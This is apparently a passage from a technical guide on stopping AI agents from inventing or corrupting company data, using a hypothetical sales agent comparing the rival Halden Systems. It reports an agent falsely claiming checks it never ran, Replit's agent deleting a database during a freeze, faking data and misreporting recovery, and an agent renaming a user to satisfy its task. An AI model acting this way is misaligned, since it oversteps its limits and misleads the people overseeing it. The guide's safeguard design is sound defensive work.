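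Agents make the same mistake with actions that silently fail. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to tell several coworkers that their passwords were invalid. After finishing a chat with Mike Chen, it tried to open one with Mark Johnson, but the click didn't work. The screen text still showed Mike's chat, but the agent carried on as if it had changed chats and sent Mark's password information to Mike. A reader of the log would have seen the same screen before and after the click, followed by a message that made sense only in Mark's chat.

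In the study, 10 of the 13 models hallucinated most often when a task could not be completed at all, for instance when a user asked the agent to fill in a field that the form didn't have. Hallucination rates in this situation ranged from 35% to 65%. The Halden agent is in the same position because the certificate field is missing, and tests that reward guessing may have taught the model to fill such gaps.

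### Questions nobody prepared the agent for

The product manager's question at step 5 is reasonable, but the agent answers "about 200" with no way of knowing whether that is true. Zhang and colleagues describe a very similar case. An agent asked a coworker for the list of participants at a company meeting, and the coworker asked which department had organised it. DeepSeek-chat said it was Engineering, though nothing in its input supported that. GPT-4o also answered as though it knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had set the task.

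An invented reply is hard to trace because other people act on it. The product manager sent slides headed "Offer for 200 seats", so the number now also appears in the right-hand column, where it looks like information from a colleague. Only its earlier appearance at step 6 shows that the agent invented it, so anyone searching the log has to look for the first appearance of a value.

Some agents in the study even invented the other person's reply when none had arrived, then proceeded. The log then has a step that relies on an answer, but no incoming message that contains it. The researchers suspect that training for open-ended chat encourages this behavior, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

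### The agent's report of its own work

In its note at step 8, the agent claims to have checked price, ownership and certification. It looked up the price but ignored the result, its ownership search found nothing, and its certificate lookup never ran. To find this kind of fault, a reader has to match each claimed action with a tool call and its result, since a call that ended in an error doesn't count as a check. Software can do much of this matching, because the log is a complete list of the agent's tool calls.

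An agent can also cite a real source that has little to do with its claim. According to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" in a biological-risk exercise with expert teams. Matching claims with tool calls would not catch this, because the agent may well have found and opened the source. Someone has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

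### How often agents invent

To measure these faults, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, which covered websites, office software, customer service, programming and a simulated company. They chose moments where an agent was likely to hallucinate but had enough evidence in its input to act correctly. They saved the instructions, history and latest observation from each moment, then asked every model for the next action, so that all the models faced the same decision. They also used OpenAI's o4-mini to create variants by rewriting details such as a colleague's question.

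The same model read each agent's reasoning and action and scored the action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. It agreed with human judges on 75.6% of a sample of 160 cases. When the researchers let its output vary at random, it gave the same score as before in 82% to 85% of cases. Small gaps between models, such as the one between GPT-4o at 33.9% and the open model Qwen2.5-32B at 32.4%, therefore mean little.

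Overall hallucination rates ranged from 25.7% for DeepSeek-reasoner, which could not process some of the longer cases, to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Among models that completed the whole test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 29.0%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are out of date. The researchers also deliberately chose risky steps, so the figures don't measure how often the models hallucinated on ordinary ones.

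Developers now run related tests on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers what the company calls input hallucinations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of those tests, one set of 500 prompts required tools the model didn't have, for tasks such as reading a file or querying a database. Another 500 referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. A model failed if it claimed to have the tool or made up the missing content. Both sets resemble the certificate lookup at step 3.

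By September, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. On factual questions without tools, however, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A firm that upgraded the Halden agent to this model might therefore see it claim fewer certificate lookups that it never made, but should not expect it to stop supplying prices from memory.

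### Finding the step at fault

A person can read an eight-step log quickly, but a firm whose agent runs hundreds of times a day will want software to do it. Liu and colleagues tested how well language models can find the step that caused a wrong answer. They collected 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, from seven agent systems, and human annotators found hallucinations in 443 of the runs. They defined the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Even people found this step difficult to identify, and their first judgements agreed 77.9% of the time.

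The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, against 8.7% for random guessing. It did best on faulty reasoning, at 64.4%. Faults in tool use were much harder to locate. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them, and the best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached 19.4%, against 7.2% for random guessing. GPT-5's score fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

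Deciding whether a run contained any hallucination was not much easier. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, but 64% of the runs contained hallucinations, so a program that labeled every run hallucinated would have been right that often.

These results probably understate what a model could do with ordinary logs. The researchers had removed the easy cases, including every run on which four strong models already agreed. The models also were not given the right answer, whereas a firm can give its checker the competitor entry that lists $40. When GPT-5 received the log one step at a time and had to judge each step before seeing the next, its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it had to process more than three times as much text.

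### Errors over a long run

A small risk at each step can add up. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing an invention, independent of the other steps. A 50-step run then has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.99^50), and an eight-step run like Halden's has a 7.7% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over 50 steps, the risk at each step would have to be about one in a thousand.

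Real steps are not independent, because whatever the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, usually with nothing to mark which parts it invented. Once the Halden agent has written $55 at step 7, it is very likely to write $55 again at step 8. Lin and colleagues describe how faults can spread and accumulate this way.

This clustering changes how many runs are affected. At an average of 1% per step, 1,000 runs of 50 steps contain about 500 faulty steps. If faults come in groups of five, they affect only about 100 runs, or 10%, but each of those runs contains several related errors. At the same average rate, the share of affected runs can range from 1%, if all 50 steps in a run fail together, to 50%, if no run has more than one fault.

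The risk also varies from step to step. Copying a price from a complete entry is fairly safe, but writing about certificates after a failed lookup is not, so a short run with one empty result can be riskier than a long run without any. This is another reason not to use the MIRAGE-Bench rates in such a calculation, which at 30% per step would put an invention in 94% of eight-step runs. Some inventions do no lasting harm, because a later result contradicts them and the agent corrects itself.

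Errors in separate runs can also share a cause. The agent encounters the missing certificate field every time a salesperson asks about any competitor's certification. Checking those runs one by one would mean correcting the same mistake repeatedly, while adding the field and assigning someone to fill it in could prevent most of these errors.

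## Deciding which data counts as the record, and who may change it

Adding a certificate field to the competitor database takes a few minutes, but deciding who may fill it in, what counts as evidence and what a blank means takes longer. Many firms have never settled these questions because the people who read their data used common sense to fill the gaps. A salesperson who sees an empty field assumes that nobody has entered the information yet, while an agent may write "not certified".

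The firm first decides which source has authority over each field, then gives every entity an identifier, then decides what to store with each value. It should let the agent write to the record only after these steps, because until then nobody can tell a good entry from a bad one.

### Authority over each field

No single system is the best source for everything about a company. If the company is a customer, the firm's billing system is the best source for the price it pays, because that system produces the invoices. The official company register is a better source for the legal name and, in countries where it lists shareholders, for ownership. The customer database is probably better than both for the name of the person to call. The firm therefore needs a list that gives the authoritative source and the person responsible for each field, instead of a single rule that the customer database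 is the system of record.

A useful way to identify the authoritative source for a fact is to ask where an error would cause problems first. If a price in the billing system is wrong, a customer complains about an invoice within weeks, while the same error in a slide deck can go unnoticed for years. Other systems may keep copies of the billing system's price, as long as each copy names its source and the date it was made.

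*AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, recommends that agents fetch prices and stock levels from the authoritative source each time, because stored copies go out of date. It also suggests that when a lookup fails, the agent can continue from the model's general knowledge and say so. That may be fine for a casual question, but in the Halden comparison it would produce the $55 again with a disclaimer, which a database's price field can't store.

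### Identifiers and names

An identifier is a code that refers to exactly one entity and never changes. Names make poor identifiers because companies share them and change them. Halden Systems, for example, might trade as "Halden", have used another name until 2019, and share its name with an unrelated company in Germany. The firm keeping the record can use an official number where one exists, such as a company registration number or the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier used in finance, and assign its own code otherwise. It then lists the legal name, trading names, former names and common misspellings under that code. If Halden changes its name, the owner of the entry adds the new name, and everything else stays attached to the same code.

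Products need identifiers too. The $40 is the price of one product in one edition and currency, and a comparison can be wrong because it uses that price for a different product, edition or currency.

The lookup has to find the identifier that a question refers to, but writing to the wrong entity is a more serious mistake than reading the wrong one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. Across 36 older models, agents acted without asking in 79% of runs when the search returned only the first match, 54% when it also said there were two matches, and 20% when it listed both.

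Three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never acted when the search gave the number of matches or listed both records. But when it returned one match and no hint of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A better model can't fix this, because if every lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. Zhao and colleagues prove that it will then act equally often in both cases before it asks a question.

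They also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing test of retail customer service. When the lookup returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also asked for the street and returned an account only if it matched, agents completed nearly the same share of tasks as they had with one customer. This worked for users who knew their street and gave it truthfully. For the Halden agent, the lookup should list every match, and the database should reject any write that gives a name where it needs an identifier.

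### What to store with each value

A bare "$40" gives nobody a way to check it. A complete entry for Halden's price might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 40 US dollars per seat, standard edition |
| Provenance | Halden's public price list, with a saved copy; entered by the pricing analyst on 15 January 2026 |
| Owner | The pricing analyst |
| Next review | 15 April 2026 |
| Validity interval | From 1 January 2026, no known end |
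| Replaces | The 2025 entry of $38 |

The saved copy preserves the price as it was recorded, since the linked page may show a different one later. The review date lets software flag a value that is overdue for review before the agent uses it. The last line keeps the old price so that readers can see why a comparison from last autumn lists $38.

Recording the provenance of each answer can help people find errors. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a two-person project to build a program that answers set questions about manufacturers by reading their websites. One of the researchers noticed an answer whose listed source began "Prior knowledge of", followed by the company's name. The model had answered from memory, which made the researcher suspicious of two earlier experiments that had each reported answers to all 20 questions.

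The project had saved every answer, so the researcher could recheck them without rerunning anything. The program had been counting replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Without those replies, two scores of 20 fell to 14 and 12. After a fix, new runs scored 18 each. This is one small project, described by people who built its tools, but a firm that had stored only the scores would have had no answers to recheck and would still believe the original scores.

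### When a fact held and when the firm recorded it

Suppose Halden raises its price to $45 on 1 March and the analyst notices on 20 March. On 10 March, the agent tells a customer that Halden charges $40. To judge whether the agent made a mistake, the firm needs to know both what Halden charged and what the record contained that day.

Bitemporal data answers both questions by keeping two pairs of dates, one for when a fact held in the world and one for when the database listed it. On 20 March the database closes the old entry, rather than letting the analyst overwrite it, and adds two new ones.

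| Price | Held from | Held until | In the record from | In the record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1 January | No known end | 15 January | 20 March |
| $40 | 1 January | 28 February | 20 March | Now |
| $45 | 1 March | No known end | 20 March | Now |

A program that checks the current record finds that Halden charged $45 on 10 March. When it checks the record as it stood that day, it finds $40, which is what the agent would have seen. The agent's statement was faithful to the record but incorrect, so the remedy is to update the record faster.

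An investigator could not reach this conclusion with only one pair of dates. If the analyst had simply corrected the price and its start date, the investigator would find $45 from 1 March onwards and might think the agent had invented the $40. If the database stored only the date of entry, the agent would report that the price rose on 20 March.

The same scheme separates a change from a correction. If the analyst had discovered that the price was $45 all along, the new row would start on 1 January. The analyst can also enter an announced July price in May, and the lookup can skip it until July. Software should choose the row, because a model that receives all three rows may not use the dates correctly.

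Many databases can keep the second pair of dates automatically. For a few dozen competitors, a spreadsheet with four date columns is enough.

### Blank fields

Whatever the data doesn't contain is false under a closed-world reading and unknown under an open-world reading. If the payroll system is closed-world, a person who is not in it does not draw a salary. A missing phone number for Halden's chief executive in an open-world contact list doesn't show that the chief executive has no phone.

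The closed-world reading works only when the data is complete, and completeness can differ between fields in the same database. The firm's list of its own products is complete, but its list of Halden's products contains only the one the analyst cared about, so "Halden sells a single product" would be another invented fact.

A blank certificate field can easily become "Halden is not certified". When nobody has filled in the field, the database returns its marker for a missing value. In Python, which is often used for agent software, that marker usually arrives as the word "None". A simple program that pastes the entry into the model's input then produces the line "Security certificate: None". In plain English, that line means Halden has no certificate, so the model makes no mistake in this case when it writes that. A tick-box is worse, because a box that nobody has touched looks the same as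 a "no" from the start.

The fix is to allow three values in the field (yes, no and unknown), start every entry at "unknown" and forbid blanks. A "no" should need a source just as a "yes" does, such as a written statement from Halden or a certifier's complete list. An "unknown" entry can also record whether anyone has looked, because "nobody has checked" and "the analyst searched on 3 March and found nothing" call for different next steps. The model could still write "not certified" for an unknown, but nothing in its input would imply that. Software can also count the unknowns and send them to the field's owner as a to-do list.

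### What a program can verify

A firm can keep a fact in a document, a relational table or a knowledge graph. A relational table has rows and columns, and rows in different tables refer to each other by identifier. A knowledge graph stores facts as named links between entities, such as "Halden Systems, owned by, its founders". The choice affects how much of the agent's output ordinary software can check.

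| Form | What a program can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | That a quotation appears word for word in a particular version | Whether a paraphrase follows from the text |
| Relational tables | That a value matches its field, has the right type and belongs to a company that exists | Anything that has no column |
| Knowledge graphs | That a link between two entities exists, directly or through others, and runs in the right direction | That a missing link is false, unless someone keeps that kind of link complete |

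The $55 is easier to catch with a table than with a folder of price lists. The takeover shows the weakness of documents more clearly. "Halden acquired a rival" and "a rival acquired Halden" contain the same words, so a program that searches for those words can't tell which company bought the other. A table with one column for the owner and another for the company it owns shows which is which.

Graphs are most useful for questions about chains of relationships, such as whether Halden and one of the firm's suppliers have the same parent through three holding companies. A firm that only needs to know who owns Halden doesn't need one. A sales agent could reasonably use a table of the facts it may state, with each value linked to the document that supports it.

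Firms that want a graph often have a language model extract it from documents, which reintroduces the risk of hallucinated facts. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a store of about 1.4 billion claims that models extracted from scientific papers. An audit of 100 papers found a hallucination rate of 0.97%. That rate is low, but across the whole store it would mean more than 13 million invented claims. The audit did not measure how many facts the extraction missed. A graph made this way needs the same safeguards as any other data an agent saves.

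### Facts about other companies

The firm sets its own prices, so its price list can't be wrong about them in the way it can be wrong about those of Halden, a competitor. The most the firm can record about a competitor is who said what, and when. An agent that writes "Halden's website listed $40 on 15 January" is therefore making a better supported claim than one that writes "Halden charges $40".

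The firm can still rank outside sources field by field. Halden's own price list is the best source for its list price, the register for its legal name, and the certifying body for its certificate. A customer's report that Halden quoted $32 is evidence of a discount, so it belongs in a separate field and doesn't contradict the $40 list price.

Labelling claims by kind of source helps to keep such claims apart. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether agents assert only what their sources support, using categories that include direct observation, testimony, hearsay and knowledge that comes with a role. It places agents in 250 fictional worlds, nearly all of which contain a distorted rumour, and checks whether they repeat rumours as fact or claim to have witnessed something they only heard about. A sales team could manage with fewer categories: published by Halden, confirmed by an official body,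 told to us by a customer, and heard second-hand. The agent could then be allowed to put claims from the first two categories in a comparison and to show the others only to the salesperson.

Ownership needs the strictest rule because a false statement about it can damage a company that has no chance to correct the statement, as the Munich publishers found. If the register doesn't list Halden's owners, the entry should be "unknown", even if many blog posts name a buyer.

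### Agents that change the record

The Halden agent saved its invented $55 to an official field in the customer database. The database then added the date and, if the agent was using the salesperson's login, the salesperson's name. A colleague who looked up the figure would see something very much like governed data.

The best-known case of an agent damaging a company's data comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

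The made-up records received less attention. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent kept "creating fake data, fake reports" to cover up bugs. In a video, Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people the agent had created. A made-up person can have a valid name, job title and email address, so format checks would pass all of these records, and only their provenance could separate them from real ones.

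heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation for the deletion: "I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". This is generated text and poor evidence of why the model acted. But if the order of events is right, an empty result led to a destructive command, which is the closed-world mistake with more damaging results. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, which was false too, since restoring an earlier version worked.

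Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025), and none of these changes depends on the model behaving better.

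*TheAgentCompany* (2024), which tests agents on office work in a simulated software company, describes an agent that changed the company's data to fit its task. The agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question on the company's chat system but couldn't find that person, so it renamed another user to the missing colleague's name. A search for the name would then succeed, and so would any check that relied on names.

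The paper gives this as an example and does not report how often it happened. The models were also much weaker than today's, and the best completed 30% of the tasks. But the permission that made the example possible is still common. An agent that can rename entities can make almost any statement about them match the record.

### How an invention spreads through stored data

A false value that stays in the store can multiply, because the agent reads its earlier output and writes it down again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They made up a company, Baldrix Holdings, with a single figure of 68.91 million, and a store of ten records about it. In the main experiment, nine of the ten had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a program picked eight records at random, asked a model for the figure and added the answer to the store, without ever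 removing anything.

Of 220 runs, all but 3.6% ended with the store either mostly right or almost entirely wrong. Depending on the model, the false value took over in 68% to 100% of runs. In two runs of the same model, the first draw contained seven false records out of eight. One run began with a correct answer and ended with 7% of the store false. The other began with the false figure and ended with 99.4% false (159 of 160 records), the highest share possible because the one true record from the start could not be removed.

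Starting with nine false records out of ten is extreme, but in a smaller test with one false record in ten, the false value still took over in 53% of runs. The rate fell to 3% when the search ranked records by similarity to the question, as most real systems do, because the ranking kept returning the same records. With the same ranking and nine false records in ten, the false value took over every time. Larger models were no safer. In tests of frontier models, the false value took over in 85% of runs, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

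Models repeated false records less often when they knew the subject well. In a version with real capital cities, models that saw only false records repeated the error 41% of the time for the facts they knew best and 71% of the time for those they knew least. Halden's price would be among the least-known facts.

The researchers don't claim that these rates apply to working systems, and a properly organised record avoids the worst of the problem. Their store was a collection of notes in which each repetition of a claim counted as more evidence for it. If a table holds one current price per product, the agent can write $55 a hundred times and the table will still hold a single value, with a link to the $40 it replaced. Old values remain in the history, but the lookup doesn't return them as evidence.

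One remedy they tested, adding 15 correct records, reduced takeovers from 47% to 20% when the records came at the start, but only to 40% when they came at the end. One correct record makes up a larger share of a store of 11 than of a store of 160, so it is better to clean the data before the agent starts using it. They also tested a gate that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of the store. When most of the store was false, the gate rejected corrections and drove every model to about 99% false.

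Agents' notes on their own work can go wrong in the same way. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied an agent that wrote itself a lesson after each failed attempt at a simulated household task. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed such notes, it kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and added them to the instructions for writing the note, 86% of notes named the right object, but the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, and GPT-4o mini did not confuse the objects.

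Newer models make subtler errors. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to go ahead, with "no need to check with me". The agent's note turns this into the rule "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions", which would apply to every later task even though the user never gave that permission. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the raw history of each run, drawing up new lessons for each task, and then discarding them so that a faulty lesson doesn't affect the next task. The Halden firm could do the same by keeping its logs and treating the agent's summaries as disposable.

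### Safeguards for writing

The most effective safeguard is a staging area, a separate table for changes the agent proposes. The lookup doesn't read from it, so a proposal can't influence later runs. Each proposal includes the identifier, the field, the current value, the new value, a link to the source and the step in the log where the new value first appeared. Software can reject any proposal without a source before a person sees it, a check that would have stopped the $55.

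*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for testing. A gateway blocks and records every change that an agent attempts in a simulated company, so researchers can count the mistakes without any of them taking effect. One failure the benchmark covers is an agent telling a customer about a change that the system rejected. The staging tool should therefore return "proposed, not saved", never just "OK".

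A model that screens proposals is more useful for sorting them than for approving them. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had a model rate five times how well the available evidence supported a fact, and saved the fact only if the average reached 0.7 out of 1. On short, clear texts, half of the candidate facts were wrong, but only 1.2% of the saved ones were. On long conversations, with 50 true statements and 50 altered ones, the gate stopped about 35 of the altered statements and 21 of the true ones. The test on conversations also favored the gate, because it compared each statement with a memory that already contained the right facts.

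An agent should not approve a change it proposed. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes how an agent can break a rule, misread why it failed and store advice to break the rule again. Its remedy is to have separate models do the task, draw the lesson and review it, and to require unanimous agreement before anything enters memory. For facts about Halden, the owner of the field should review the change.

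Reviewing everything would cost more than it saves. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposed prices are wrong and each wrong price costs the firm $300 in lost business. An unreviewed price then costs $6 on average, so a $2 review is worthwhile if it catches more than a third of the errors. A wrong call note that costs $10 isn't worth reviewing at the same error rate, because the expected loss is 20 cents. The rules might look like this:

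| Field | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Notes on a sales call | Save directly, with a label |
| A competitor's list price | Propose, with a link; the analyst approves |
| Ownership and certificates | Propose, with a link to the official source; the owner approves |
| Names, identifiers, permissions and provenance | Nothing |

The rule in the last row would have prevented the renaming in the simulated company. It also keeps the agent from removing the label on its own work.

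That label should name both the person and the software. The project in *Beyond Memory* uses lines such as "by: A. Smith via claude-code", so nobody mistakes the agent's entry for one Smith typed. But a label that only the model reads may do little. In the Baldrix experiments, marking the source of each record changed nothing unless the mark was related to whether the record was true. It is safer to have the lookup leave out machine-written values whenever the agent needs evidence, because the ban on citing them then doesn't depend on the model.

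Copying a value can bypass this ban. If a weekly report takes the $55 from the customer database and the agent later reads the report, the figure seems to come from a second source. The label therefore has to be copied with the value. When the analyst approves a proposal, the entry should cite Halden's price list and the analyst, because the agent's output was never evidence for it.

Some errors will get through, so the firm needs to be able to undo them. If every write is labelled with the number of the run that made it, software can reverse everything a faulty run saved and list the later entries that relied on it. People should practise restoring the data before they need to, and should not ask the agent whether it is possible, because Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his database could not be rolled back.

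An undo function can also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a tool to reverse their actions, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the agents went ahead in some runs even though a search had counted a second match, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. The software, not the agent, should therefore notify the field's owner of every change. Rollback also reaches only the firm's own systems, so if the agent has emailed the $55 figure to a customer, somebody has to write to the customer.

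## Getting the right record to the model

The agent can use Halden's entry in the competitor database only once the entry is in the model's input. Software can put it there in four ways, and each can return the wrong data without an error message.

| Route | A question it suits | Typical silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search in documents | What support does Halden promise its customers? | A passage about a company with a similar name |
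| Exact lookup by identifier | What is Halden's list price? | Another company's identifier |
| Generated database query | How much business did we lose to Halden last quarter? | A query that runs but joins the wrong tables |
| Walk through a knowledge graph | Do Halden and one of our suppliers have the same owner? | A missing link that looks like a "no" |

An agent can have all four as tools. The firm should tell it which to use for which facts, because a model that searches documents for a price may find one in an old slide deck.

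### Searching documents by similarity

In the usual form of RAG, software splits the firm's documents into passages before anyone asks a question, and a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and adds the few passages with the closest numbers to the language model's input.

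Similarity search works well for questions about prose, where nobody can predict the wording of the answer, but poorly for finding prices. Suppose the firm also has documents about Halden Software, an unrelated company that charges $70 per seat. The sentence "Halden Software costs $70 per seat" is a very close match for a question about the price of Halden Systems. The search also returns the closest passages even when none is relevant, unless someone sets a minimum score.

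According to AWS, small passages work better for precise facts and larger ones for context. But a small passage can lose the name of the company it describes. For example, "Support is available on weekdays" may come from a page that names Halden Software only in its heading. Software can prevent this by attaching a company identifier to each passage when it splits the documents, then searching only passages with the right one.

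### Looking up an identifier

For an exact lookup, the model puts an identifier, such as C-1042 for Halden Systems, in a tool call. Ordinary software then runs a query that a person wrote and tested in advance, and returns the current price with its source and dates. This is the best method for any fact the firm knows its salespeople will need, because the model supplies only the identifier and the name of the field. But somebody has to build a lookup for each kind of question.

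The model can still invent the identifier. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), which is about agents in manufacturing, gives the example of "BOND-1", a plausible code for a bonding station that matches nothing in the real system. Format checks don't catch such codes. A well-built lookup returns an error for an unknown code, but if the model writes a code that belongs to another company, such as C-1043 for Halden Software, the tool will return that company's price. To prevent this, the tool can accept only identifiers that an earlier search in the same run returned. It can also include the company's full name in each result, which makes a mismatch visible in the log.

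### Generating a database query

Nobody can write a lookup in advance for every total or comparison a salesperson might want. When no lookup exists, the model can be given a description of the tables, called a schema, and write a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. The database runs the query and returns rows, which the model uses to write its answer.

A large company may have thousands of tables, too many to describe in one input, so software first has to find the relevant ones. *Schema-First Retrieval* (Agrawal and Indukuri, 2026) treats this as a separate search problem, with a system that searches past queries and descriptions of tables, columns and business measures. On a set of 857 questions, adding the past queries raised the share of needed tables that appeared in the top five results from 52.1% to 92.3%. Descriptions may still not be enough, because many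 column names give no clue to what the columns contain. The agent in *APEX-SQL* (2026) explores the stored data before it writes the query, so it has less to guess.

A query that names a nonexistent table fails with an error, and the model can try again, but a query that uses the wrong existing table may return a wrong number without an error. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses simulated company databases, including one for a bank with four overlapping customer tables: CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY. Any of the four could supply an answer to "how many customers do we have?" Among queries that ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 87.4% of the time on databases of 10 tables, 74.9% on databases of about 50 and 68.7% on databases of about 170.

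### Following links in a graph

To check whether Halden and a supplier share an owner, software starts at Halden's identifier and follows "owned by" links until there are no more or it reaches a set limit. It does the same for the supplier, then compares the two chains. SQL can do this too, but the query is awkward because nobody knows in advance how many companies lie between the supplier and its ultimate owner.

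Suppose Halden's founders also own a holding company, which owns the supplier, but nobody has recorded who owns the holding company. The walk stops there without reaching a shared owner. If the tool returns only "no match", the model may write that the two companies are unrelated. The tool should return both ownership chains and how each one ended, for instance "holding company, owner not recorded".

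### Halden Systems or Halden Software

Every route depends on knowing which company the question is about. If the salesperson types only "Halden", software has to match the name to the right record.

The software first collects candidates with a quick search of all the names stored under each identifier. This search should be broad, because later steps can't choose a company that it missed. Here it finds Halden Systems and Halden Software. The software then scores each candidate on the available evidence. The points below are made up and assume that the salesperson has mentioned the customer they are meeting.

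| Evidence | Halden Systems | Halden Software |
|---|---|---|
| Name contains "Halden" | 40 | 40 |
| Sells a product like the firm's | 20 | 20 |
| Listed as a competitor for this customer | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

The rule might be to accept the top candidate if it has at least 80 points and leads by at least 20. Halden Systems passes. If the salesperson hasn't mentioned a customer, both companies score 60 and the agent has to ask. The lead matters as much as the score because two candidates with 95 points each are as hard to tell apart as two with 60. The agent's question should include a detail that distinguishes the companies, such as their products or locations. A firm can set the points and thresholds by testing them on past requests where it knows which company the salesperson meant.

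Matching is harder when people use words that the database doesn't. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) tests queries for the issue tracker Jira. Models that wrote a query in one attempt were right more than 90% of the time when the request used literal wording, but less than 30% of the time when it was paraphrased. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, describes similar mismatches in American vehicle-safety data, which lists "CHEVROLET" and "Chrysler (FCA US, LLC)" where people may write "Chevy" and "Stellantis". A search for complaints about "Stellantis" could run without errors and find none, making the company's safety record look excellent.

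Sometimes the evidence needed to match two records doesn't exist. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* describes a test in which an agent had to decide whether to merge customer records left over from an acquisition. Claude Fable 5 noted that nobody had ever linked these identities to the customer registry, but recommended merging a hundred of them anyway. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that no safe merge was possible.

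### Agreed definitions of business terms

Even with the right company and the right tables, a query can calculate the wrong thing. Suppose the salesperson asks how much business the firm lost to Halden last quarter. The customer database has one table of deals and another with a line for each product in a deal, which also records the competitor the customer was considering. Three deals mention Halden.

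| Deal | Value | Product lines that list Halden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 3 | Lost |
| B | $40,000 | 1 | Lost |
| C | $50,000 | 1 | Customer cancelled the project |

On its own, the model might join the two tables, keep every deal the firm didn't win and add up the values. Deal A appears three times in the joined table, once for each product line, so the total is 3 × $60,000 + $40,000 + $50,000 = $270,000. The query runs without an error, and the figure looks reasonable.

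A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions of business terms, placed between the model and the tables. It might define "lost business" as only deals with the outcome "lost", with each deal counted once and quarters following the firm's financial year. The answer is then $60,000 + $40,000 = $100,000.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms of semantic layer. One is a document that goes into the model's input, and the model still writes the SQL. The other is a program that builds the SQL from the definition when the model sends it a request such as "lost business, Halden Systems, last quarter". The program can't count deal A three times, but the model can still request the wrong measure.

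Somebody also has to write the definitions. *Semantic Grounding as a Hallucination Mitigation Layer for Reliable AI Agents* (Tuteja, Bisht and Bedi, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) proposes using small language models to work out what a company's tables mean, with people checking the uncertain cases. The paper reports that this reduces overconfident actions on ambiguous inputs, and argues that it matters more for reliability than using a larger model. The division of labour seems sensible, since a person who knows the firm can quickly decide whether a cancelled project counts as lost business.

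### Tests of the semantic layer

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) was an influential early test that gave GPT-4 a set of 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, the model received the definitions of 13 tables and wrote SQL. In the other, it received a description of the business concepts and their relationships, and wrote queries for a knowledge graph. Software translated those queries into SQL and ran them on the same data.

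Accuracy was 16.7% with direct SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, direct SQL was never right, while the graph version was right a little over a third of the time. The researchers worked at data.world, whose platform did the translation. The graph version also gave GPT-4 business context that the table definitions lacked, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the graph and is at least as much a test of a semantic layer.

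In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared direct SQL with a semantic layer on 11 questions from the same benchmark, running each question 20 times. Their employer, dbt Labs, sells a semantic layer.

| Model and tables | Direct SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), original tables | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
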